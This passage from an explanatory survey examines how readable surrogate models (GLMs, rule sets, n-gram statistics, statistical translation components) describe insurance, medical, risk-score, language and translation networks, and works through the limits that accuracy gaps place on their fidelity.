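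Next, maidrr groups values with similar risk. It chooses the number of groups k that minimises

Σ w(z − z̃)² + λ log k,

where the sum runs over the values of the input, z is the partial dependence at a value, z̃ is the average for its group, and w is the share of policyholders with that value. Only neighbouring ages can share a group, but any two makes of car can, and in one portfolio 41 makes became 11 groups. An input whose values all end up in a single group drops out of the model. The program treats pairs of inputs that interact strongly in a similar way.

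The last step is to fit a GLM to the groups, using real claims as the target rather than the boosted model's predictions. The choice of λ also depends on how well the GLM predicts real claims. The boosted model sets the boundaries between categories, but the GLM estimates the size of each surcharge from the claims, so the procedure is not strictly distillation.

Henckaerts and colleagues tested maidrr on six motor-insurance portfolios, each with 4 to 19 inputs. Their boosted models contained 474 to 3,216 trees. For comparison, they fitted a linear model and a decision tree directly to the boosted model's predictions. They measured accuracy by Poisson deviance, an error measure for counts, and fidelity by r² against the boosted model. In the table, "loss" is the percentage by which a model's deviance exceeds the boosted model's.

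| Portfolio | Policyholders | Loss, GLM | Loss, linear | Loss, tree | r², GLM | r², linear | r², tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ausprivauto | 67,856 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| bemtpl | 163,210 | 0.49 | 1.15 | 1.68 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| freMPL | 137,254 | 1.80 | 18.39 | 4.82 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| freMTPL | 677,925 | 0.92 | 6.35 | 2.66 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| norauto | 183,999 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
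| pricingame | 99,859 | 0.48 | 2.53 | 2.13 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Average | | 0.64 | 4.79 | 1.97 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The GLM was the most accurate of the three on every portfolio. It was also the most faithful on five of the six, although it was the only one not fitted to the boosted model's outputs. Some of this advantage comes from extra complexity. The tree had a maximum depth of four, which allows at most 16 different predictions, while the GLM could have up to 15 groups for each input as well as interactions. A fairer comparison would hold the number of adjustable parameters constant.

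The small losses in accuracy are hard to interpret. In the bemtpl portfolio, 89 percent of policyholders made no claim, and who claims in a given year depends largely on chance, so every model's deviance is large and the differences between models are small. If the boosted model had beaten a flat rate for everyone by only 3 percent, a 0.64 percent increase in deviance would erase about a fifth of that improvement. The comparison includes neither a flat rate nor a GLM built by hand by an actuary, so it does not show how much the boosted model improved on the insurers' old method.

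The resulting GLM is readable. In the norauto portfolio, it predicts 0.09 claims a year for an older man who lives in a medium-risk region and has no limit on the distance he may drive. A limit of 8,000 kilometres multiplies this by 0.47, the riskiest region multiplies it by 1.26, and a correction for having both multiplies it by 0.92, which gives about 0.05. An insurer who thinks one of these factors is unfair can find it in the table and change it.

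A high average fidelity can hide large differences for individuals. Henckaerts and colleagues made up three drivers for the bemtpl portfolio, where the GLM's r² was 0.94. For the riskiest one, a young Brussels driver with a powerful diesel car, the boosted model predicted 0.285 claims a year and the GLM predicted 0.386. The reasons behind the two predictions were much the same, but with everything else equal the driver would pay 36 percent more under the GLM. The explanation is still accurate if the insurer charges the GLM's price, as the researchers intend. If the insurer charged the boosted model's price and used the GLM to explain it, the explanation would be off by about a third for this driver.

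### Rule sets that do better than the network

A surrogate can even outperform the model it imitates. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) used artificial evolution to turn small medical networks into sets of rules, built from conditions such as "this measurement is above that threshold". The program keeps a population of 100 rule sets, recombines and mutates them for 200 generations, and favours those that agree with the network on more patients. A second version also favours rule sets with fewer conditions.

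The researchers used data on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. They trained each network on patients with typical measurements (the middle 80, 90 or 95 percent of the data) and kept the patients with extreme values for a separate test. For breast cancer at the 90 percent split, favouring short rules reduced the average length from 73 conditions to 1.9. Across all nine combinations of dataset and split, the short rule sets averaged between 1.5 and 13.9 conditions.

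On typical patients, the short rule sets were less accurate than the network in eight of the nine combinations, usually by one to three percentage points. On extreme patients, they were more accurate in seven of the nine. The largest gap was for breast cancer at the 80 percent split, where the network classified about 75.9 percent of the extreme patients correctly and the rules about 92.5 percent.

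This makes the rules more accurate than the network but less faithful to it. They can only be right more often by disagreeing with the network, here on at least 16.6 percent of the extreme patients. A doctor who read the rules to learn how the network treats unusual patients would greatly overestimate its accuracy. The paper's results tables report agreement with the true diagnoses, not with the network, so they do not show how faithful the rules were.

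Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the network smooths out noise in the original labels and so gives evolution a better target. Their control experiment offers little support for this in the case of short rules. When they evolved short rule sets directly on the true diagnoses, without the network, these were more accurate on extreme patients than the distilled ones in five of the nine combinations, and the average difference was only 0.2 percentage points. The short rules' advantage over the network therefore seems to come from their length, and someone who only wanted a good readable model for these diseases could have skipped the network.

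The researchers also tried distilling without patient data, by generating random measurements within the normal range of each input and having the network label them. The resulting rules were less accurate on real patients. For heart disease at the 80 percent split, accuracy on typical patients fell from 90.0 to 83.5 percent. Kodavanti and colleagues think the network behaves badly in regions where it had little training data, and that the rules copied this behaviour. If so, these rules may have described the network better over the full range of inputs, although they were worse at diagnosis.

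### Fitting the same model twice

When a surrogate assigns a high risk to some group, the cause may lie in the successor or in the world it was trained to predict. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, separate the two by fitting the same kind of readable model twice to the same people. The first fit, the *mimic model*, predicts the successor's scores. The second, the *outcome model*, predicts what actually happened. Both have the form

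h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + …,

where each h is a curve that shows how one input raises or lowers the risk. Because the curves simply add up, a researcher can subtract one model's curve for age from the other's and read off the ages at which the successor assigns too much or too little risk. The two targets must be on the same scale, so the researchers first adjusted any scores that did not rise in a straight line with the risk.

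They checked the method on scores whose inputs they knew. One was a published formula for the risk that a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon, which gives 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point each for two others. The mimic model recovered these values and gave zero to everything else. The Chicago police had released a dataset with 16 inputs and said that their score used only 8 of them. The mimic model's curves were flat for the other 8, which included race and sex. The outcome model's curves for those 8 were not flat, so those inputs contained information about risk that the score left out.

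Tan and colleagues then examined COMPAS, the risk score from Rudin's example. Prior offences had a similar effect in both models. But compared with the outcomes, the mimic model assigned too much risk to African Americans and women, and too little to white defendants and defendants aged 18 and 19. Tan and colleagues warn that the outcomes may reflect discrimination, in which case the racial gap could be larger than it looks.

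The COMPAS results are less secure than the checks, because no surrogate imitated the score well. The typical error was about 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10, and adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced it only from 2.0 to 1.98. The researchers suspected that COMPAS used information missing from their data. If that information also helps to predict reoffending, the mimic model and the outcome model should both do badly on the same people. The two models' errors correlated at between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS, and hardly at all for the other three scores the researchers tested. A missing input related to race could produce part of the racial gap, much as Rudin argued about ProPublica's analysis.

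The same design would suit chess, where nobody appears to have tried it. A researcher could fit the thirteen classical terms once to the network's scores and once to the results of engine games from the same positions. If king safety got a low weight in both fits, the old king-safety formula probably predicts results poorly. A low weight only in the fit to the network would suggest that the network neglects something that affects results.

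### Different surrogates, equal fit

Tan and colleagues imitated COMPAS with several kinds of model. The typical error was 2.11 points for a linear model, 2.01 for the curves, 2.00 for curves with interactions and 2.02 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. These models describe the score in different ways, and their fit gives little reason to prefer any of them. Among models that predict outcomes, a varied group with similar accuracy is Rudin's Rashomon set. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, treat this variety as an opportunity, since a developer can pick the simplest or fairest model. But it makes one particular system harder to explain, because at most one of two conflicting descriptions of how that system works can be right.

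Two good surrogates can also disagree with each other. If each matches a network's yes-or-no decisions 95 percent of the time, they can still contradict each other in up to 10 percent of cases, and even when their decisions agree, their explanations can differ. Refitting a surrogate on fresh samples exposes some of this instability. Poyiadzi and colleagues did this 500 times for each region they studied and plotted the spread of the coefficients. A reader can put more trust in a tree if nearly every refit begins with the same split.

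### Imitations that fall short

A surrogate can have low fidelity for reasons other than being too simple. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) showed this by distilling one network (the *teacher*) into another (the *student*). In the most telling experiments, the two networks had the same design, so the student could in principle have copied the teacher perfectly by ending up with the same weights.

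The student model usually did not match the teacher it was trained to copy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the student agreed with the teacher on only 79 percent of the images it had trained on. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised this to 83 percent. In a further test, the student started from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. When the teacher's weights made up 25 percent or less of the mixture, training still produced a poor copy. At 37.5 percent, agreement jumped to nearly 100 percent. The student therefore had the capacity to match the teacher, but training from random weights did not get it there. On an easier task, recognising handwritten digits with a small network, the student reached over 99 percent agreement.

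How far this applies to readable surrogates depends on their form. Least squares finds the best weights for a linear model, so a poor fit means that the form or the inputs are inadequate. TREPAN chooses one split at a time and never revisits it, and NeuroRule searches partly at random, so either may miss a better tree or rule set of the same size. A researcher who reports that no short set of rules can describe a network may have shown only that one search failed to find one.

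Stanton and colleagues also found that a student's accuracy is a poor guide to its fidelity. In some experiments the student was more accurate than its teacher, and became less accurate as it matched the teacher more closely. However, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a strong positive correlation between fidelity and the benefit of distillation with small training sets, although fidelity never reached 100 percent. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared the reasoning that student and teacher language models wrote out. Distillation made their reasoning more alike than ordinary training did, but the correlation between this similarity and performance was weak and not statistically significant. This matters little to developers who want a cheaper model, since they need only the performance, but anyone using a student to explain its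 teacher has to measure fidelity separately.

### Faithful only on familiar inputs

High measured fidelity may not carry over to new kinds of input. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small language models to close brackets correctly in strings such as "([]{})", with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. They then simplified part of each model's internal computation and compared the simplified version with the original. These simplified versions are not trained on a network's outputs, as surrogates are, but people use both to understand a network through something simpler.

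When the researchers reduced a key part of the model's computation to four dimensions, its predictions stayed nearly the same on bracket patterns that had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original model remained almost perfect, but the simplified one often gave different predictions. Anyone who had studied only the simplified version would have concluded that the model could not generalise. Another simplification overstated how well the model generalises, doing slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in training.

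They found a similar gap in larger models that completed computer code. The models were trained on Java, and simplified versions matched them less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was widest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. On these names, simplifying one component lowered agreement with the original model to 75 percent in Java and to as little as 61 percent in the other languages. There was no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting.

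One likely reason is that simplification keeps whatever accounts for most of the variation in familiar data. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows this in a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping only the two main dimensions of the network's activations left the easy feature perfectly readable, but accuracy on the hard one was no better than chance with fewer than four. Similarly, a surrogate with a penalty on complexity will leave out a rule that matters in one case in a thousand, even if that rule decides every case of a kind that becomes common later.

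Testing whether the readable model matches the successor is easier than testing accuracy, because the target is the successor's own output, so nobody needs to know the right answer. An insurer can run both models on drivers who are rare in its portfolio, and a chess researcher can run both on composed positions that never occur in master games.

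## Describing language models and translators with older statistical models

Neural language models replaced a predecessor that people can read completely, because it consists only of counts. An *n-gram* is a sequence of n words, and an *n-gram model* predicts the next word from how often each word followed the last n − 1 words in its training text. (Most current models divide text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, but "word" will do for both here.) For a context C and a possible next word t, the model calculates

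P(t | C) = (times C was followed by t) / (times C was followed by any word).

If "the tired dog" occurs four times in the training text and "slept" comes next in three of them, "slept" gets a probability of 0.75. Most long sequences never occur, even in a huge text. The usual remedy is *back-off*: try the last seven words, then the last six if those seven never occurred together, and so on.

A *transformer*, the type of neural network behind most current language models, also gives a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can compare its predictions directly with those of an n-gram model. Unlike a surrogate, which learns from the network's outputs, an n-gram model learns from the original text. The two sets of predictions should still agree somewhat. Izzo (2026) points out in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* that a network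 that could output any probabilities would do best on its training text by reproducing the counts for each full context.

### Rules that keep, drop or blank out words

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) extends the n-gram model with rules that can keep each word of the context, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard that matches any word. The table applies three such rules to the context "the tired dog", with invented counts.

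| Treatment of "tired" | Sequence counted | Occurrences | Followed by "slept" | Probability of "slept" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | the tired dog | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Drop | the dog | 200 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Blank out | the (any word) dog | 50 | 6 | 0.12 |

Replacing "tired" with a blank in "the tired dog" combines the counts for "the tired dog", "the brown dog" and "the furry dog". This is useful if the adjective makes little difference to what comes next, and it gives a prediction even if "the tired dog" never occurred in the training text.

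For each prediction, Nguyen picks the rule whose probabilities q are closest to the transformer's probabilities p. The measure of closeness is the *variational distance*, ½ Σ|p − q|, summed over all possible next words. It is 0 if the probabilities match and 1 if the rule and the transformer have no possible word in common. Suppose the transformer gives "slept" 0.10, "barked" 0.60 and "ran" 0.30, while the rule that blanks out "tired" gives 0.12, 0.50 and 0.38. The distance is ½ × (0.02 + 0.10 + 0.08) = 0.10. Nguyen then checks whether the chosen rule and the transformer have the same top choice.

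The main test used a transformer with 160 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The test covered about 22,000 predictions in 100 new stories. Nguyen repeated it with a 1.4-billion-parameter transformer trained on Wikipedia. The table shows how often the top choices matched when the rules could use up to seven words of context.

| Rule for each prediction | Stories | Wikipedia |
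|---|---|---|
| Fixed back-off | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Best rule that keeps an unbroken run of the latest words | 65.6% | 52.8% |
| Best rule that keeps or drops words | 71.1% | 58.3% |
| Best rule that keeps, drops or blanks out words | 78.0% | 65.0% |

The abstract gives slightly higher figures, 79 percent for the stories and 68 percent for Wikipedia. These come from picking rules by a different distance measure, the largest difference in probability for any single word. Nguyen counts 378 distinct rules, although the paper's definitions seem to give 610. The lower figure appears to leave out rules that reach back between one and six words.

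### Choosing the rule after seeing the answer

Fixed back-off always uses the longest run of recent words that occurs in the training text, so it can predict the transformer's choice without running the transformer. The other methods use the transformer's answer to choose a rule. Letting the length of the run vary adds no new kind of rule, since back-off already uses a run of some length. The gain of 8.9 percentage points on the stories therefore comes entirely from choosing the rule after seeing the answer. Adding rules that drop or blank out words gains another 12.4 points. Some of that gain may come from better rules, but the larger set of rules also offers many more chances of a match.

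Nguyen recognises that a set with one rule for every word in the vocabulary, each predicting its own word with certainty, would always contain a rule whose top choice matched the transformer's. Nguyen replies that such rules would usually be far from the transformer's probabilities, while the average distance on the stories fell from 0.466 for fixed back-off to 0.274 for the full set. But this fall is weak evidence, because adding rules to a set can never increase the smallest distance. A better check would be to build the same number of rules from unrelated contexts and see how often the best of them matched the transformer.

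Nguyen presents the rules as descriptions, not explanations, of the transformer's predictions. By Nguyen's definition, a description only requires that some available rule comes close to each prediction after the fact, while an explanation would say why a particular rule applies and so predict when it will. In one story, after "Roxy loved to", both the transformer and the closest rule predicted "play". The rule kept "loved to" and the full stop before the name, but blanked out "Roxy". This suggests that the name made no difference, but finding the closest rule doesn't test that. A researcher could test it by changing the name and rerunning the transformer.

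Nguyen found a partial way to predict when a rule will fit, though not which rule it will be. Five transformers trained on the same stories in different orders gave nearly the same probabilities for some contexts and very different ones for others. Where they agreed closely, one of the rules usually came close to their probabilities too, even if the context was rare in the training text.

### Short statistics first, longer ones later

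Early in training, the transformer's predictions moved closer to those of rules of every length. Later, they moved away from those of rules that used up to four words of context, but kept moving closer to those of rules that used six and seven. Statistics based on short contexts therefore describe the network best partway through training, before it has learned to make full use of longer contexts.

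Nguyen found a similar but smaller shift when comparing transformers of different sizes, each trained for one pass through the stories. With one word of context, the average distance to the best rule was 0.692 for the transformer with 160 million parameters and 0.718 for the one with 1.4 billion. With seven words, it was about 0.274 for both. The share of matching top choices stayed at about 78 percent, although the larger transformer predicted the stories better.

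Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found the same order of learning in models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They used output regression, as Pálsson and Björnsson did for chess. At each stage of training, they predicted a word's log probability under the model from three quantities: how common the word is, its 5-gram probability, and how close its meaning is to that of the words before it. The regression used the same weights for every word, so the researchers could not choose a different rule for each prediction.

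Early in training, when the models relied heavily on word frequency, r² peaked between 0.86 and 0.98, depending on the model. It then fell, most of all for the largest models, but stayed above 0.5. By then, the largest models were already doing better than the small ones on standard tests. Much of the variation is between common and rare words, and a formula can capture that without identifying the model's top choice, so an r² of 0.5 does not mean that the formula gets half of the predictions right. The test was also fairly easy for statistics on short word sequences, because each word had only its own sentence as context.

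*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) also reports a weaker link in larger models. The rank correlation with 5-gram scores was 0.57 for a model with 70 million parameters and 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion, although the 5-gram counts came from Wikipedia, not the models' training text. Nguyen's nearly constant 78 percent is compatible with these results, because choosing a new rule for each prediction can hide a larger transformer's shift away from any one rule.

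### Infini-gram and longer contexts

Tables of n-grams grow very quickly with n, so older models rarely went beyond five words. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removed this limit. Its model finds the longest run of words at the end of the context that also occurs in a reference text, then counts what followed it there. To make this fast, the program sorts every position in the text alphabetically by the words that begin there. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so the program can count them by finding only the first and the last. The combined index covers five trillion tokens.

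Infini-gram gave the correct next token in human-written text a probability above one half 47 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for a 5-gram model. This rose to above 75 percent when at least 15 preceding tokens matched text in its corpus. Infini-gram agreed with text generated by neural models with up to 70 billion parameters about as often as with human text, so this agreement reveals little about how the neural models work.

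Liu and colleagues also averaged infini-gram's probabilities with those of a neural model. They measured the result by *perplexity*, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 10 for a model as uncertain as if it had ten equally likely tokens to choose from. The cleanest comparison uses neural models trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text that was also infini-gram's reference text. Adding infini-gram reduced the gap between the model's perplexity and 1 by 25 percent for a model with 125 million parameters, and by 12 percent for one with 6.7 billion. Infini-gram's counts therefore still contained information that the networks had not learned to use, though less of it for the larger network. The combination was not good at writing, because infini-gram sometimes predicted irrelevant words that took the text off topic.

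Researchers also use infini-gram to trace a model's outputs to its training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes OLMoTrace, a program that finds the longest passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in its training text. A match shows where the model could have learned the wording, but not how the model produced it.

Izzo used infini-gram's index to compare the predictions of the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with exact counts from the Pile. Izzo rejected back-off because training pushes a network towards the counts for the full context, not those for a shortened one. The comparison therefore covers only contexts that occur in the training text and uses one rule fixed in advance. On about 20 percent of roughly 84,000 contexts, the match was nearly perfect, with a variational distance of at most 0.0056. Izzo deliberately included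 many short and frequent contexts, so the 20 percent figure is not an estimate for ordinary text. Agreement generally increased with model size.

Many of the best matches were fixed phrases in computer code and web pages, where only one continuation is likely. Many of the worst were contexts that occur only once or twice. For example, "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" had a single continuation in the Pile, so the count gave it a probability of 1, while the largest model spread its probability over many words. The model's answer is more sensible here, and the count describes it poorly. More surprisingly, the models also matched the counts poorly on some contexts that occur over 10,000 times and have many possible continuations. Among frequent contexts, the largest model was further from the counts when the continuations were more varied, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

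Chance differences between training runs do not explain all of this. Izzo compared models of the same size trained with different random starting points and data orders. At the larger sizes, these models were closer to one another than to the counts, so they had learned something in common that the counts do not capture.

In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) built "tree-grams", more elaborate statistical models that combine neighbouring words in pairs, then combine the results, until one summary covers the whole context. On children's stories, tree-grams predicted the next word about as well as deep transformers for sequences of up to about eight tokens. The transformers did better on longer sequences, though Das and colleagues say that better training methods might narrow the gap. Even where the models are equally accurate, they may make different predictions. Tree-grams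 also learn hidden features of their own, so a reader can't check them against a table of counts.

None of this work tests the strongest current models. Their developers rarely publish the training text, so outsiders usually cannot compute the counts. Nguyen also doubts that rules about particular words could describe how a model responds to a request for a rhyming poem about mathematics. Rules about categories of words might do better, but counting sequences alone would not be enough to find them.

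### A neural translator through the parts of its predecessor

Statistical translation systems, which neural networks displaced in the 2010s, had separate parts for separate jobs. Li (2022), in *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning*, describes how such a system would translate a French sentence F by looking for the English sentence E with the highest value of

P(F | E) × P(E).

P(E) comes from a language model, usually an n-gram model, and is high if E is fluent English. P(F | E) comes from a translation model and is high if the words of E and F correspond. The system also has to put the translated phrases in the right order. Developers could inspect and improve each part separately, whereas a neural translator does everything in a single network.

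Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2021) used the three tasks named in their paper's title, *Language Modeling, Lexical Translation, Reordering*, to describe how a neural translator learns. They trained networks to translate from English into German and Russian, saved copies during training, and examined the translations each copy produced.

To measure fluency, they scored the translations with n-gram models of the target language. For translation quality, they used BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human one, and checked how often the network's top choice was the correct next token. For word order, they used a statistical program to match each translated word to its source word, then measured how much the two orders differed. One of their measures is the number of swaps of neighbouring words needed to turn one order into the other, divided by the largest number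 that could be needed. If only the last two words of a four-word sentence change places, the score is one swap out of a possible six, or 0.17.

In the first 500 steps of training, the English–Russian network produced only the ten most frequent tokens. It then moved on to common pairs and longer stock phrases, which had little to do with the source sentence. The n-gram scores of its output rose well above those of human translations, because stock phrases are easy for an n-gram model to predict. Next, the network began to use the source, and its translations became nearly word-for-word. After 20,000 steps, a quarter of the training, their quality was already good. Between 40,000 and 80,000 steps, BLEU rose by only 0.4 points, but the word order kept moving away from the English order. One earlier checkpoint left out "configuration" when translating "axis configuration", apparently because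 Russian needs the two words in the opposite order.

Evidence from inside the network supports the first two stages. Voita and colleagues estimated how much each prediction depended on the source sentence rather than on the part of the translation already written. The source's share first fell, then rose quickly, then changed little. An older type of network and a transformer built like a language model went through the same three stages.

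These measurements show that the old division of labour is a useful way to describe what changes during training, but not that the network contains a separate part for each job. Only the n-gram scores come from running a part of the old system. The description also helped improve some fast translators, which write all their words at once. Developers usually train these on the output of a fully trained ordinary translator. Voita and colleagues used partly trained translators as teachers instead, because they are nearly as good and keep a simpler word order, and a basic fast translator gained more than one BLEU point. The networks were small by current standards and learned from at most 5.8 million sentence pairs, so the stages may look different in a large language model that learns to translate alongside many other tasks.

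### Whether attention weights are word alignments

The statistical systems learned their translations from *word alignments*, which link each word of a sentence to its counterparts in the translation. Neural translators have a component that looks similar, called *attention*. For each word the network produces, attention gives the source words weights that add up to 1 and combines information from them in those proportions. The researchers who introduced attention to translation described these weights as "soft" alignments.

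Others tested this by making a network reproduce a human translation and linking each translated word to the source word with the largest weight. They compared the links with ones that people had drawn, using the *alignment error rate*. If all of the human links are equally certain, this is

1 − 2 × (links in both sets) / (links in one set + links in the other).

If people drew ten links and the program proposed ten, of which eight were correct, the error rate is 1 − 16/20, or 20 percent.

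In Li's survey, a transformer's plain attention weights aligned German and English words with an error rate of 32.6 percent, even in the best layer. The rate for GIZA++, a statistical alignment program from the early 2000s, was 18.7 percent. In 2020, researchers lowered the attention error rate to 17.9 percent, partly by reading the weights one step later, when the network takes in the word it has just produced. The network therefore holds alignment information about as good as GIZA++'s, but its plain attention weights reflect that information poorly.

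The weights also serve other purposes. According to Li, Ghader and Monz found that attention matched alignments much better for nouns than for verbs, although the network translated verbs more accurately on average. If attention were only alignment, closer matches should go with better translations. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that when a word depends mainly on the words already written, as in the middle of "ladies and gentlemen", the largest weight often falls on the final full stop or the end-of-sentence marker. They suspect this is how the network ignores the source sentence when predicting the word doesn't require it.

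Attention can also do other jobs for which developers of statistical systems used special features. Voita's *Neural Machine Translation Inside Out* describes a translator that also received the previous sentence, through a single attention layer. When the source sentence contained an ambiguous "it", the layer gave most weight to the noun that "it" referred to, such as "heart". This matters in Russian because the pronoun's form depends on the noun's gender. Nobody had separately trained the network to do this. These weights are stronger evidence than ordinary attention weights because the previous sentence could affect the translation only through this layer.

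## How much explanation is lost when the new system is better

Stockfish's thirteen terms accounted for less than half of the variance in its network's scores, and statistics on short word sequences described language models less well late in training than early on. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable when a readable model makes more mistakes than its successor, because the two must differ by at least enough to produce the gap in accuracy.

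### Right and wrong answers

Suppose a successor is right in 92 percent of cases and a surrogate in 85 percent. Let a be the share of cases where only the successor is right, and b the share where only the surrogate is right. The accuracy gap is then a − b. Whenever exactly one of them is right, they have given different answers, so they disagree in at least

a + b = (a − b) + 2b

of all cases. Since b cannot be negative, the disagreement is at least as large as the accuracy gap. Here the gap is 7 percentage points, so no surrogate with this accuracy can be more than 93 percent faithful.

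It falls short of 93 percent if it is ever right where the successor is wrong. Suppose that happens in 3 percent of cases.

| | Surrogate right | Surrogate wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor right | 82 | 10 | 92 |
| Successor wrong | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

If there are only two possible answers, such as accepting or refusing a loan, two systems that are both wrong give the same answer, so the disagreement is 13 percent and the fidelity 87 percent. With more possible answers, they can be wrong in different ways, and the disagreement could reach 18 percent.

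A surrogate with 87 percent fidelity to the successor still gives the wrong output in every case where only the successor is right, and those cases make up 10 percent of the total. This is true by definition, but the fidelity figure doesn't show it because it averages over all cases. The cases where only the successor is right matter most to someone who wants to know what it has learned, because they are where it improves on the readable model. Of the 15 cases in 100 that the surrogate gets wrong, it matches the successor in only 5.

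Higher fidelity does not necessarily help. If the surrogate also copied the successor's mistakes in the 3 percent of cases where only the surrogate had been right, its fidelity would rise to 90 percent and its accuracy would fall to 82 percent. It would still fail to match the successor in the same 10 percent of cases.

Two equally accurate systems can still disagree. If each is right in 92 percent of cases, they may fail in the same 8 percent or in entirely different ones, so with two possible answers they can disagree in anywhere from 0 to 16 percent of cases. In general, the disagreement rate lies between the difference of the two error rates and their sum, which is 7 to 23 percent for the original pair.

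### Numerical predictions

Chess evaluators and insurance models give numbers, and for these the link between accuracy and fidelity can be exact. Let y be the result of a game (1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss), f the successor's prediction from a position and g the surrogate's. Angle brackets again stand for an average. Writing y − g as (y − f) + (f − g), squaring and averaging gives

⟨(y − g)²⟩ − ⟨(y − f)²⟩ = ⟨(f − g)²⟩ + 2⟨(y − f)(f − g)⟩.

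The left side is the surrogate's extra error. The first term on the right is its *infidelity*, the average squared difference between the two predictions.

If the successor predicts the *conditional mean* m, the average result of many games from the same position, then y − f averages zero for any one position. Since f − g is fixed for that position, the last term is zero, and the surrogate's infidelity exactly equals its extra error. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020), a paper on testing economic theories, uses the same extra error to measure a model's distance from the true relationship.

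A surrogate can be almost as accurate as the successor and still make noticeably different predictions. Suppose the successor's squared error is 0.16 and the surrogate's is 0.17, an increase of 6 percent. The infidelity is 0.01, and its square root is 0.1, so the two predictions typically differ by about 10 percentage points of expected score. The increase in error looks small because most of the error comes from the unpredictability of games, which affects both models equally. The readable insurance model that raised one driver's price by 36 percent lost similarly little accuracy.

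If the successor is not perfect, the last term remains. Rearranged, the equation becomes

infidelity = extra error + 2⟨(m − f)(g − f)⟩.

This *cross term* is positive if the surrogate's predictions tend to differ from the successor's in the direction of the truth. Suppose the true average for a position is 0.6, the successor predicts 0.7 and the surrogate predicts 0.5. Both are off by 0.1, so the surrogate has no extra squared error, but the squared difference between the two predictions is 0.04. If the surrogate predicts 0.9 instead, the squared difference is still 0.04, but the extra squared error is 0.08. An imperfect successor's lead in accuracy can therefore be smaller or larger than the infidelity.

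Even then, there is a weaker guarantee that the root-mean-square difference between the two predictions is at least the difference between their root-mean-square errors. With errors of 0.16 and 0.17, this minimum is only about 0.012, compared with 0.1 for a perfect successor.

The cross term also limits an axiom for engineering simulations. *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* (Taylor, Louis and Mocko, 2025) proposes that a surrogate is always less faithful to reality (less accurate, in the terms used here) than the model that generated its training data. No surrogate can be more accurate than a model that predicts the conditional mean, but a surrogate can be more accurate than an imperfect model if it departs from that model in the right places. The short medical rule sets did so on patients with extreme measurements.

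### The best that the old features can do

The old features limit how accurate any surrogate built from them can be. Suppose two positions have the same values on all thirteen classical terms, but the network scores one at +1 and the other at +2. A formula that uses only those terms must give both the same score. The average, +1.5, minimizes the squared error but is still off by 0.5 for each position.

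The same reasoning applies to a whole sample. Let c stand for the list of terms in a position, and sort the positions into groups that share the same list. The best prediction for each group is its average network score, ⟨f | c⟩. The law of total variance divides the variance of the network's scores accordingly:

Var(f) = Var(⟨f | c⟩) + ⟨Var(f | c)⟩.

Var(⟨f | c⟩) measures how much the group averages differ from one another, and ⟨Var(f | c)⟩ how much scores vary within groups. No function of the terms can account for variation within a group, so the highest possible r² is

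Var(⟨f | c⟩) / Var(f).

If we add two more positions that share a different list of terms from the first two and have scores of −1 and −2, the total variance across all four is 2.5. Of this, 0.25 lies within the groups, so the highest possible r² is 0.9.

This formula is harder to apply to real chess positions because the classical terms are so finely graded that few positions in a sample would share all thirteen values. If every position had its own list of values, a function that looked up the network's score for each list would reach an r² of 1. Like evaluator B's table, it would match every score without giving anyone a rule to read. The limit is informative only for functions that also work on new positions. A researcher could estimate it by training a flexible model, such as boosted trees, on the thirteen terms and testing it on positions left out of the training. Apart from sampling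 error, the limit is at least as high as any r² obtained this way. Pálsson and Björnsson's 0.497 for Stockfish 14.1 is therefore a minimum, and the true limit could be much higher.

The limit for the features is also separate from how well the old system performed with them. The classical evaluator is one function of its terms, a sum in which every weight is 1. The best function of the same terms will predict results at least as accurately, and more accurately unless the developers had already found the best combination. Taylor and colleagues give an extreme example of a useful signal with the wrong weight. A model that predicts coin tosses correctly only 20 percent of the time contains more information than one that is right half the time, because reversing its predictions makes them right 80 percent of the time.

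Chess researchers have long considered this kind of refitting. *Comparing Typical Opening Move Choices Made by Humans and Chess Engines* suggests adjusting an evaluator's weights on material, mobility, king safety and similar features until its preferred moves resemble those of another engine. An engine improved this way would play better without any new features. The classical evaluator's deficit of about 250 Elo therefore does not measure what its features fail to capture.

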